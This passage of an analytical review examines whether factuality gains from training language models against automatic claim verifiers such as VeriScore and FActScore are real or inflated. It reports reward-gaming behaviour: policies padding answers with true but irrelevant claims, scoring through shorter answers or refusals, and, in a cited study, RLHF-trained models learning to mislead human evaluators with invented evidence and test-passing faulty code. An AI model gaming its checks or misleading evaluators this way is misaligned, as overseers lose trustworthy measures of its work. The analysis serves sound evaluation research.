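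Liu and Wang similarly present the 0.6 penalty in their reward as the best trade-off between recall and accuracy, with accuracy averaged over the three benchmarks on which they report their main gains.

The choice of checkpoint can matter just as much when gains are small. KnowRL, by Ren and colleagues, reports its main results after 150 training steps and also gives scores after 100 and 200. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, its policy based on a DeepSeek model scored 36.6 after 100 steps, 38.2 after 150 and 36.7 after 200. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples scored 37.1. KnowRL beats that baseline at 150 steps but loses to it at 100 and 200, so the ranking depends on the choice of checkpoint, whether or not test scores guided that choice. The TruthfulQA score measures word overlap with reference answers, so the claim verifier's errors don't affect the scoring.

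### The same model as reward judge and evaluator

Liu and Wang start their main policy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For an early training reward, the same model judges whether answers are relevant, claims are checkable and the listed claims match the reasoning. They then use it to measure how much the policy improved on those three qualities. Higher scores show that the policy learned to score well with this judge, which is weaker evidence of improvement than higher scores from a model with no part in training. These scores are separate from the VeriScore accuracy figures.

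Wang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both as the training judge and to score the policies on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether an answer stays within a supplied document. For FActScore and LongFact, where the policy answers from memory, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The table gives claim-level accuracy for the policies whose training also rewarded an accurate summary of their reasoning.

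| Benchmark | Evaluation judge | MiMo-7B, before and after | Qwen3-4B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | GPT-OSS-120B, the training judge | 85.2%, 94.0% | 83.6%, 93.1% |
| FActScore | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.1%, 27.2% | 28.7%, 75.7% |
| LongFact | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.7%, 91.2% | 89.9%, 97.3% |

Both policies improved under a judge that wasn't used in their training, which is good evidence that they learned more than the quirks of GPT-OSS-120B. However, the two judges scored different benchmarks, so the table can't show whether scores from the training judge overstated the gain on FACTS Grounding.

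The accuracy of whole answers rose more, but overlap is probably a smaller problem here than answer length. MiMo-7B went from 35.0% to 79.4% on FACTS Grounding while its answers shrank from about 14 claims to 5. An answer counts as accurate only if every claim in it passes. If each claim has an 85.2% chance of passing, independently of the others, a 14-claim answer passes 11% of the time and a 5-claim answer 45% of the time. Shorter answers would therefore have raised the score substantially even if the claims had been no more reliable.

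Refusals also raise the score, even with a perfectly independent verifier, because Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as correct. Qwen3-4B's whole-answer accuracy on FActScore rose from 5.0% to 44.2% after training. In their human evaluation, the trained model refused about 30% of those questions, so refusals may account for most of the final score.

### Papers that test on short questions

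A claim verifier's errors are less likely to affect the results of the remaining three papers, because their evaluations don't extract claims from long answers and check them.

Xie and colleagues also try to limit the errors during training. Their method, FARCA, splits the model's reasoning into facts and scores each one with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small model that rates how well evidence supports a statement. It then removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and scores the fact again. If the score barely changes, the first verdict probably didn't depend on that evidence, and FARCA gives it less weight. In a pilot with human labels, three verifiers were all more accurate on facts whose scores changed more when the evidence was removed.

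Qwen2.5-3B's average score on four hallucination benchmarks rose from 17.9 to 25.4 after FARCA training. A policy rewarded only for correct final answers and proper formatting reached 23.2, so checking the reasoning added about two points. FARCA averaged 24.4 without its test of how much each verdict depended on the evidence. GPT-4o extracted facts during training and judged answers in the evaluation. Because these are different tasks, sharing the model links training and evaluation less closely than sharing a claim judge would, though GPT-4o could still be biased toward certain phrasing.

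KnowRL's fact check affects the reward only when the final answer is wrong. A correct answer earns 2 points regardless of the reasoning. A wrong answer starts at −1 and gains up to one point for facts in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports, with the full point given for 15 or more. Unsupported facts don't lower the reward. KnowRL uses GPT-4o-mini to decide whether answers are correct, both for the reward and on three of its benchmarks.

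On one of these, SimpleQA, the DeepSeek-based policy rose from 1.9% to 4.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 4.1%. The score covers only questions the model didn't refuse, so refusing hard questions could also raise it. When Xie and colleagues ran KnowRL as a baseline for FARCA, it averaged 22.7, slightly below the policy that learned only from final answers and formatting.

The gains from checking facts in FARCA and KnowRL are smaller than those in several of the long-form papers. Recalling an obscure fact in one sentence is a different task from writing a reliable biography, so circular evaluation may not explain the difference. Training can make a biography more accurate by teaching the policy to leave out doubtful claims, even if the policy learns no new facts.

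In TruthRL (Wei et al.), the overlap is in the scoring rule itself. The training reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The main evaluation measure, the truthfulness score, is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, which equals the average reward a policy would earn on the test questions.

When Llama-3.1-8B answered without retrieved documents, its truthfulness score, averaged over four benchmarks, rose from −20.9 to 10.5. Accuracy fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%, while wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. The model mostly learned to abstain where it had previously guessed. That is an improvement for anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one, but a reader who cared only about accuracy would prefer the version trained without credit for abstaining, which answered 36.7% correctly. Wei and colleagues report accuracy and wrong answers separately,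 so readers can apply their own weights.

### Why researchers accept the overlap

Cost is the reason Li and colleagues state most openly. FActScore's original software relied on ChatGPT, which they considered too expensive, and on an old copy of Wikipedia. They replaced both, and used Qwen2.5-72B for the other benchmarks too. In their timing tests, VeriScore needed about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens to check a single answer.

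Evaluation also requires checking many claims. KLCF's test sets contain 1,250 questions, so at 50 claims per answer, scoring one policy would mean checking about 62,500 claims. The main comparison for the 14-billion-parameter model has 12 entries, which would bring the total to about 750,000, slightly more than the number of claims labelled for training. Using a more expensive judge for all of them would add a serious cost, but rescoring only the starting model and the final policy would take a sixth of the checks.

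Comparability is another reason, though researchers tend to show it in their choices more than they state it. Liu and Wang could compare their results with those of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues because both papers used VeriScore. If they had used only a different verifier, they would have lost that baseline, because they didn't have the other policy's answers to rescore. This is a good reason to keep the familiar verifier, but it doesn't rule out adding a second one.

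Some researchers also struggle to find another judge that works well. Wang and colleagues list their dependence on GPT-OSS-120B as a limitation. In early experiments, training with Gemini-Flash as the judge gave worse results, and they found GPT-OSS-120B stricter on questions with reference documents. This explains why they used GPT-OSS-120B for training better than it explains why they used it for evaluation. They already used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score two other benchmarks, so they could probably have used it for a second score on FACTS Grounding.

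## What did people find when they rechecked the claims?

Two studies from 2023 trained a model on an automatic checker's verdicts, then had people judge its output from before and after training. In both studies, people confirmed a large improvement. One study also contains strong signs of false-positive drift, and the other reports too little about its sample to rule drift out. Such checks are rare. Of the ten papers compared above, only FactTune had people recheck claims.

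### FactTune: people and FActScore on the same policies

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the preferred answer in each training pair and to score the trained policy. To check whether their results were specific to FActScore, they hired people through Prolific, a crowdwork platform. Each person received a question, an answer and the title of a Wikipedia article to check the answer against. Without seeing FActScore's claims or verdicts, each person counted the facts in the answer and then the incorrect ones.

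| Task | Scored by | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
| Medical questions | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

The two gains are almost the same on biographies, so most of the improvement there is very unlikely to be an artefact of FActScore. On medical questions, FActScore's gain is 9.6 points larger.

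The close match on biographies doesn't quite rule out drift, because a verifier with constant error rates should understate a gain. If the human scores are correct, 41.8% of the facts were false before training and FActScore's result was 8.7 points too high, so it must have accepted at least a fifth of the false ones. With constant error rates, it could then have measured a gain of at most 20.9 points, but it measured 25.2. After training, its result was still 7.5 points too high, although only 15.4% of the facts were false. Some drift would explain this, or a rise in the share of true claims that FActScore accepted. But the excess is only about 4 points, and people may have divided the text into facts differently than FActScore did.

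Tian and colleagues don't report the number of answers or annotators, so we can't tell whether the 4-point discrepancy is meaningful. If people rated 20 biographies from each policy, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval around the human-rated gain would extend about 12 points either way. A real gain of 26 points would be easy to detect, but the uncertainty about its size would be larger than the 4-point discrepancy.

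The medical sample looks unusual. In the main results for the same two policies, FActScore rose by only 7.7 points on medical questions, from 63.0% to 70.7%, compared with 27.2 points in the human check. On biographies, the main gain was 24.4 points, close to the 25.2 here. The human score and FActScore may also measure different things on medical questions. An annotator who counts incorrect facts may leave out a claim that the article doesn't mention, while FActScore marks it unsupported. If training taught the policy to avoid such claims, FActScore would rise faster than the human score without counting any more false claims as supported.

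A sample biography from the trained policy shows the kind of error that can remain. It says Greta Gerwig was nominated for the Best Actress Oscar for *Lady Bird*, but her nominations for that film were for directing and writing. Because the claim is partly right, a hurried reader could miss the error as easily as a judging model could.

Tian and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count the factual errors in each answer. Its average counts correlated strongly with FActScore's, and they concluded from the two checks that the policy had not exploited their evaluation. The correlation supports the direction of the gains, since policies with fewer errors according to FActScore also had fewer according to GPT-4. But it is weak evidence of their size, because it could have been just as strong if FActScore had overstated every improvement by half.

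### Entailment rewards: a real gain with clear drift

The other before-and-after comparison comes from *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), in which Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained a model to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. The reward came from an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. They then used the same classifier to measure how many of the trained model's summaries followed from their articles.

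For 100 articles, three people answered yes or no to whether the article supported each summary, with instructions to answer no for even a slight deviation. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows the minimum share of human-rejected summaries that the classifier must have accepted.

| Model | Classifier accepts | People accept | Minimum false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 50% |
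| Ordinary training on examples the classifier accepted | 74.5% | 31.3% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger penalty for leaving the starting model | 83.2% | 39.0% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 88% |

With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that people accepted doubled, rising by 29.3 points. The share that the classifier accepted rose by a similar amount, 30.7 points, but its false-positive rate must also have risen substantially. Before reinforcement learning, that rate was between 50% and 64%, unless the classifier accepted bad summaries more readily than good ones. Afterwards, it was at least 88%.

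The formula for splitting a reported gain shows how the two totals came to match. If the classifier accepted every summary that people accepted, 14.5 points of its gain came from better summaries and 16.2 from its higher false-positive rate. The classifier would then have missed half of the real improvement, and drift would have made up the difference. The totals did not match with the stronger penalty, where the classifier's gain was 19.2 points and the human gain was 11.7.

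These figures are approximate, because the classifier scored the whole test set and people rated only 100 articles. The 95% margins on the human scores are 5 to 6 points, too small to explain a gap of this size. The raters' strictness matters more, because all three agreed in only 60% of cases on whether the article supported the summary, and some of what they rejected was minor. Training may have removed the obvious errors and left smaller ones, which any judge would be more likely to accept.

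Roit and colleagues looked at the 39 summaries that a majority of raters had rejected from the weaker-penalty policy. In 28 of them, the model had added a small detail, such as a name, a number or a job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, possibly because it relied on its own background knowledge rather than the article. Roit and colleagues admit that their policies cannot improve on errors that the reward doesn't detect.

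The real part of the gain often came from giving less detail. Researchers examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training with the stronger penalty, usually from unsupported to supported. The model had dropped a detail in 27 of them and replaced one with something broader in 13. For example, it changed a statement that two astronauts had "landed in Florida" to say that they had "returned to Earth". Readers didn't seem to mind the changes under the weaker penalty, judging that 78% of that policy's summaries contained the important information, compared with 62% before training.

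### What does unchanged agreement show?

A verifier can also guide a model without training it. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes EWE, a system that pauses while it writes, checks its latest sentence with VeriScore's models, and rewrites the sentence if it contains an unsupported claim. VeriScore then scores the finished answer. On biographies, EWE reached a VeriScore F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 49.7, compared with 43.8 for the same Llama model when it only received retrieved documents at the start.

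Six annotators labelled sentences from both systems as factual or nonfactual, to test whether this use of VeriScore had weakened its agreement with people. They could use a search engine. Of their 120 labels, 25 were "unable to decide". Agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between VeriScore and the annotators, it was 0.61 for the baseline and 0.65 for EWE.

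This is mildly reassuring, because kappa would probably have fallen if VeriScore had been much less reliable on EWE's answers. But with so few labels, only a large change would have been visible. If the 95 usable labels were split evenly between the two systems, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Suppose VeriScore accepts 50 sentences from each system and rejects another 50. People overturn 5 acceptances and 15 rejections for the baseline, and 15 acceptances and 5 rejections for EWE. Kappa is 0.60 for both systems, but the false-positive rate is 12.5% for the baseline and 25% for EWE.

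One reason to expect such a shift is that rewriting targets the false sentences VeriScore catches. If a draft contains ten false sentences and VeriScore catches eight, perfect rewriting fixes those eight. The text is then much more accurate, but VeriScore accepts both of the false sentences that remain. In practice, rewriting is imperfect and introduces new errors, so the effect should be weaker.

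For this check, Chen, Li and colleagues grouped sentences by the number of nonfactual claims VeriScore had found in them, and drew equally from each group. That gives a balanced test of agreement, but it over-represents sentences with several detected errors compared with EWE's real answers. Without reweighting, the labels can't show how many of EWE's sentences are true, or how much better it is than the baseline. The check therefore can't support the conclusion that VeriScore's guidance "has indeed enhanced the factuality of EWE". Chen, Li and colleagues also call the check relatively small.

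Agreement between an automatic checker and human annotators sometimes falls after a change in training. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained with a privacy technique that limits memorisation with one trained without it. The checker's kappa with two annotators was 0.49 and 0.48 for the ordinary model, but 0.23 and 0.34 for the private one. The annotators agreed with each other more on the private model's output (0.73, up from 0.57), so the claims hadn't become harder for people to judge. Neither model was trained on a verifier's rewards, so the drop doesn't show exploitation, but it is a reason to measure agreement separately for each model.

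### Human checks that answer another question

Some more recent papers use human raters without having them recheck claims. Wang and colleagues mention a human evaluation but report only refusal rates from it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues have no human validation of their factuality gains.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind comparison after reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. Human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%. A majority vote of four judging models favored the trained policy in 63.3% and the original in 13.3%. People and models agreed on the overall winner, but the human raters were not experts and were judging general quality, so the result is weak evidence about factual accuracy.

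Amatya and colleagues tested the verifier's labels directly. Their annotators confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore accepted, but that percentage depends on how many claims are true as well as on the verifier. Detecting drift would require separate error rates for a policy before and after training.

### Where human labels go wrong

Human re-annotation is the best available check on a training verifier, but the labels can share the verifier's errors or add new ones.

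**Shared evidence.** In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) had people check 958 claims about scientific topics. VeriScore agreed with these annotators better than OpenFActScore did (kappa of 0.27 against 0.05). However, the annotators' main reference was the set of search snippets that VeriScore had used, so Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn that the higher agreement may reflect this shared evidence rather than a better verifier. If a snippet gives the wrong year for Ines Talvik's medal, the annotator and VeriScore will probably make the same mistake.

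FactTune has a milder form of this problem. Its annotators used the same Wikipedia article as FActScore, but they could read all of it, so they could catch cases where FActScore had picked a poor passage or misjudged a claim. They were less likely to catch an error in the article itself.

High agreement between annotators can hide the same weakness. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators checked each claim from scratch and recorded their evidence, at about $7.50 per claim. Two more people then relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But these two people were given the passage behind the original judgement, so the agreement shows that people read a passage the same way and doesn't show whether they would have found the same evidence.

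Annotators in the scientific study also had low agreement with each other on factuality, with a kappa of 0.30. It reached 0.57 in the life sciences but only 0.06 in the arts and humanities. Even specialists struggle to check claims that require research. Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepFact* that experts with PhD-level knowledge, working unaided, were right on only 60.8% of a hidden set of verifiable claims. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which a verifier could challenge a label with evidence and an expert settled the dispute.

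This procedure looks useful for rechecking a trained policy, but if the training verifier is used to choose which labels to challenge, reviewers will never see a false claim that both it and the first annotator accepted. Using a different verifier, or reviewing a random sample of undisputed claims, could catch some of those errors.

Human annotators are not always more accurate than AI annotators. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators with checking tools agreed with the reference labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did.

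In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who were told to use Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully annotated a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Style of answer | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
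|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns show opposite trends. A policy that only became more assertive would have seemed more accurate to the crowdworkers even as its answers got worse.

This matters for FactTune, since Tian and colleagues noticed that training made the answers more direct and less conversational. But I don't expect tone to explain much of the 26-point gain. FactTune's annotators had to count individual facts against a named article, and they marked about 42% of the facts in the original biographies as wrong. They were evidently checking the facts, and on biographies they were stricter than FActScore.

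**Training that makes errors more convincing.** A policy trained on an automatic verifier can adapt indirectly to the weaknesses of human annotators it never sees, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on automatic rewards designed to imitate human judgement, then had people judge answers from before and after training. Correctness barely improved, but people accepted far more wrong answers.

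| Task and reward | Human false-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a long passage, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a long passage, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after training, using only questions that both versions of a model got wrong. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to try. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before.

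When the reward was actual correctness, the trained model misled people far less often. The danger therefore seems to come from weaknesses that the reward and the evaluators share. A claim verifier that searches for evidence is probably less susceptible to rhetoric than a model of human preferences, but it may well accept half-true claims, as people tend to. Training could then raise the false-positive rates of both the verifier and the human evaluators, and a human check would miss part of the increase in the verifier's errors.

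Time limits probably contributed too. Evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), and ten minutes for a program. The people who supplied the correct answers to the passage questions had no time limit and worked in groups of three to five.

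## Do the gains survive scoring by a different verifier?

In the two studies with the largest gains, policies trained on one verifier still improved by more than 20 points when another verifier scored them. But the replacement verifiers shared some parts with the originals, and researchers who retrained the same methods elsewhere found little or no gain in precision. The study that came closest to measuring inflation scored the same answers with each method's training reward and with a common verifier, but its policies had barely improved, so the size of any inflation is still unknown.

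### The same method with other models

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 7,000 synthetic questions. In the July 2026 version of their paper, the training reward came from the fast VeriScore built around Llama-3.3-70B. They scored the published results with VeriScore's original fine-tuned models, an extractor built on Mistral and a judge built on Llama 3.

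Under the original VeriScore, average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. The gain was 19 to 24 points on five of them and 33 points on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions. The average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8.

When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, for example, the starting model gave an exact founding date and a founder, both wrong, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left out these claims and correctly gave the founding year as 1736. It also added safe filler, such as saying that a major medical centre is equipped to handle emergencies.

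Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say that switching verifiers gives "partial evidence" that their policy had not simply overfitted to one VeriScore judge. That seems fair, because if the policy had learned phrases that only Llama-3.3-70B accepted, or sentences that only its extraction prompt skipped, most of the advantage should have disappeared under the original models.

The two versions of the verifier still have much in common, though. Both use VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim, search Google for evidence and count a claim as correct when the results support it, so a wrong search result could cause the same error in both. The two judging models and the policy also all come from the Llama family.

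A rough calculation suggests that these shared parts can't explain the whole gain. The human audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues implied a true-positive rate of about 81% and a false-positive rate of about 6%. At those rates, a measured precision of 45.0% means a true precision of about 52%. If true precision had stayed there, the false-positive rate would have needed to rise from 6% to 54% to produce the reported score. Even if the verifier had also begun to accept every true claim, the false-positive rate would have needed to reach about 34%. With constant error rates, true precision would have risen to about 83%, a larger gain than the reported one. The audit covered other models' answers, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that the gain is unlikely to be completely false, though it could easily be partly false.

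Human checks could narrow that range, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues list the lack of them as a limitation and call the cost prohibitive, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 100 answers from before training and 100 from after would cost $800. The researchers also acknowledge that training against one verification stack may bias a policy towards that stack's quirks, and say they used different models for training and evaluation to try to reduce that risk.

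### True statements that do not answer the question

Scoring with a different verifier doesn't help when the policy's statements are true but irrelevant. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained versions of their policy with different combinations of reward terms and scored each with the original VeriScore. They also had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with the starting model's. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained version.

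| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (the main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

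The policy rewarded for precision and detail had the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an extreme case, its answer about Leon Wildes stated that details of his work were not readily available and then discussed immigration law.

The 74.5% in the table already comes from a different version of VeriScore than the one used in training, and there is no sign of a problem in that score. The problem appeared only when the answers were judged on whether they were any good.

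The researchers chose a reward setting for the main model that scored about six points lower on precision than the highest-scoring one, in order to keep its answers relevant. This is mildly reassuring about the headline result, because choosing reward settings by their test scores can inflate a gain. The relevance reward also helped under a different judge. The small starting model was the judge during training, but when the researchers added this reward to the precision term, the policy's win rate as judged by GPT-4o rose from 43.5% to 54.4%.

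Amatya and colleagues found that the incentive to pad remained despite the relevance term. In their own, much shorter training run, biographies with more true but irrelevant claims earned higher rewards, because the precision term outweighed the relevance term. However, the policy had not yet exploited this. About 36% of its biographies contained such claims, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers.

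### An outside test of VeriScore rewards

A different group (Chen, Asai and colleagues) ran a test on different models. Their October 2025 paper introduces Binary RAR, which gives an answer a reward of 1 if a judge finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained policies on a VeriScore reward.

Qwen3-32B was the judge for both rewards, using up to ten web pages that the researchers had collected in advance for each training question. Models from a different developer scored the long-form results. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims, and GPT-4.1-mini checked them against separately retrieved passages about the subject of the question. The table also includes short questions with known answers.

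| Model and reward | Long-form hallucination rate | Wrong short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore reward | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, binary reward | 37.7% | 41.9% |

For Qwen3-8B, the VeriScore reward cut the long-form hallucination rate by 21 points, close to the 23-point improvement in the Meta study. Compared with the Meta result, this is better evidence that a model trained with a VeriScore reward learns something beyond one judge's preferences.

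The separation wasn't complete, however, because the VeriScore reward and the evaluation used the same written instructions for extracting claims and for deciding whether evidence supported them. A policy that had learned to write sentences the extraction instructions exclude, such as advice or speculation, could have kept the resulting advantage under GPT-4.1.

The binary reward did not use those instructions, yet it produced the lower hallucination rate. If similarity to the evaluation were the main source of the gains, the VeriScore policy should have had the lower rate. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the researchers stopped VeriScore training after 1,000 steps to protect general quality, while the binary runs typically lasted 2,000. For Qwen3-8B, almost all of the difference also came from biographies. On the other long-form benchmark, WildHallucinations, the two rewards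 had nearly equal rates of 29.5% and 29.2%.

The binary policy improved mostly by leaving claims out. Its average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number the evaluation accepted hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in rejected claims. This suggests that the policy learned to omit guesses rather than to get them accepted, but it doesn't prove it, because some of the 8.6 accepted claims could be false ones that replaced true ones.

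The VeriScore policy gave worse answers overall, as in the Meta ablation. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday instructions, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward, but only to 53.9 with the binary one. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that VeriScore rewards encouraged correct but irrelevant information and broad statements that were trivially true. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, and the policy again drifted towards less relevant facts. As they describe it, their VeriScore baseline had no separate relevance term, so the full Meta reward may not cause the same drop.

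### Questions with known answers

The short questions provide a check that involves no claim verifier. PopQA's questions are about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA's are graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The researchers told the models to answer "I don't know" when unsure. They scored GPQA by exact match and used GPT-4.1 to compare each PopQA answer with the known one.

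Wrong answers fell sharply, mainly because the policies abstained more. After binary training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. On PopQA, the reported figures imply that wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points and correct answers by about 2, while abstentions rose by about 47.

When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy barely moved.

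| Qwen3-8B, answer required | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| VeriScore reward | 19.6% | 47.7% |
| Binary reward | 20.6% | 48.8% |

So neither reward taught the model many new facts. The binary policy became better at abstaining when its answer was likely to be wrong. On PopQA, 40.2% of the answers it gave were correct, up from 22.3% before training. Abstaining at random would not have changed this accuracy.

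This makes the long-form gains more believable, because leaving a doubtful date out of a biography takes much the same ability as declining a question, but it doesn't confirm their size. With the VeriScore reward, Qwen3-4B's long-form hallucination rate fell by 19 points, while its wrong short answers fell by only 6.5. Perhaps the smaller model learned to omit doubtful claims without learning to decline whole questions. Part of the long-form gain might also have been specific to the shared claim instructions. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

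### When other researchers retrained the methods

In 2026, Luo and colleagues trained five models on each of the two rewards as baselines for their calibration-aware method. They used their own training questions, drawn from ELI5, a collection of Reddit threads. They evaluated the models using VeriScore with GPT-5 as its underlying model. The table shows average precision over five long-form benchmarks.

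| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

No gain in precision exceeded 2.5 points, and both rewards lowered the precision of the smallest Llama model. Training did change how many claims VeriScore could support in the Llama models' answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6% with the VeriScore reward and to 81.0% with the binary one. The answers contained more supported claims, but the share of claims that were supported stayed the same.

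Too much else changed to conclude that the original 20-point gains disappear under a stronger judge. The training questions were different, and Luo and colleagues first fine-tuned the Llama models to produce written reasoning. The scores aren't on the same scale either. Llama-3.1-8B started at 58.9% on Factory-Hard in this comparison, against 22.2% in the Meta study. Researchers may also spend less effort tuning a baseline than the method they are proposing.

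The comparison also lacks the training verifier's scores. A 20-point rise in those scores while the GPT-5 scores stayed flat would be strong evidence that the gain was specific to that verifier. If both had stayed flat, it would mean the training hadn't worked.

Amatya and colleagues report a clear case of the second kind. They retrained the Meta method with a small adapter and about a tenth of the original optimisation, and the reward stayed flat. Precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general fact-seeking instructions, while the average number of supported claims fell slightly on both. They treat this as evidence about the reduced training budget, not the method in general.

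Amatya and colleagues also tested the released model from FactAlign, an earlier method that learned from another automatic evaluator, SAFE. It scored 2.7 points above its starting model, a small gain that appeared with evidence from two different retrieval systems. However, the gain did not reappear when they repeated FactAlign's training without part of its data.

Changing the evidence source mattered much more in the comparison of methods on the common benchmark. Checking the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and changed their ranking. Most of those methods had been within a couple of points of one another, so a small shift could reorder them. A 20-point gain is more robust, but a two-point lead over another method may depend entirely on where the verifier looks for evidence.

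### A larger gain under an outside judge

In one case, the measured gain grew when a different verifier scored it. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) improved a system that searches a document collection and writes reports with citations. An optimiser called GEPA rewrote the system's instructions, using scores and written feedback from judges that were also OpenAI models. The underlying model, GPT-5.4, never changed, so this was not reinforcement learning. The reward measured whether the report answered the question and whether its citations worked, were relevant and supported the claims.

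On 500 new tasks, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. To test whether the original judges favoured models from their own developer, Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 of the tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On those 12, the gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the original judges.

A better judge could produce this pattern, because random or constant errors shrink a real gain. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions. Claude agreed with the human label on whether a source was relevant 91.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the original judge. All of the original judge's errors on relevance withheld credit. Each judge agreed with the human on whether a source supported the claim 80.0% of the time.

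The sample is too small to show that the gain really was larger. If the 12 tasks varied as much as the full set, the 95% margin of error on each gain would be about ±0.2, wide enough to include zero. The result is therefore only mild evidence against favouritism by the original judges. The optimiser also produced only seven versions of the instructions, including the original, so it had far less opportunity to adapt to a judge's errors than a policy does over thousands of training steps.

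A second experiment in the paper shows that another effect can easily be mistaken for adaptation to a verifier. Lumer and colleagues optimised the instructions against four versions of the verifier, then scored every result with one fixed version on new tasks. When the fixed version had also guided the optimisation, the gain was 0.118 on the 24 tasks used to choose the best instructions, but 0.075 on new ones. The same verifier produced both scores, so a change of verifier can't explain the difference of 0.043. The optimiser had probably picked the luckiest of several candidates on a small, noisy sample.

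With a coarser verifier with only three score levels, the difference was 0.071. The extra 0.028 reflects, at most, errors specific to that verifier, and with two runs per version it could easily be chance.

### The comparison that is still missing

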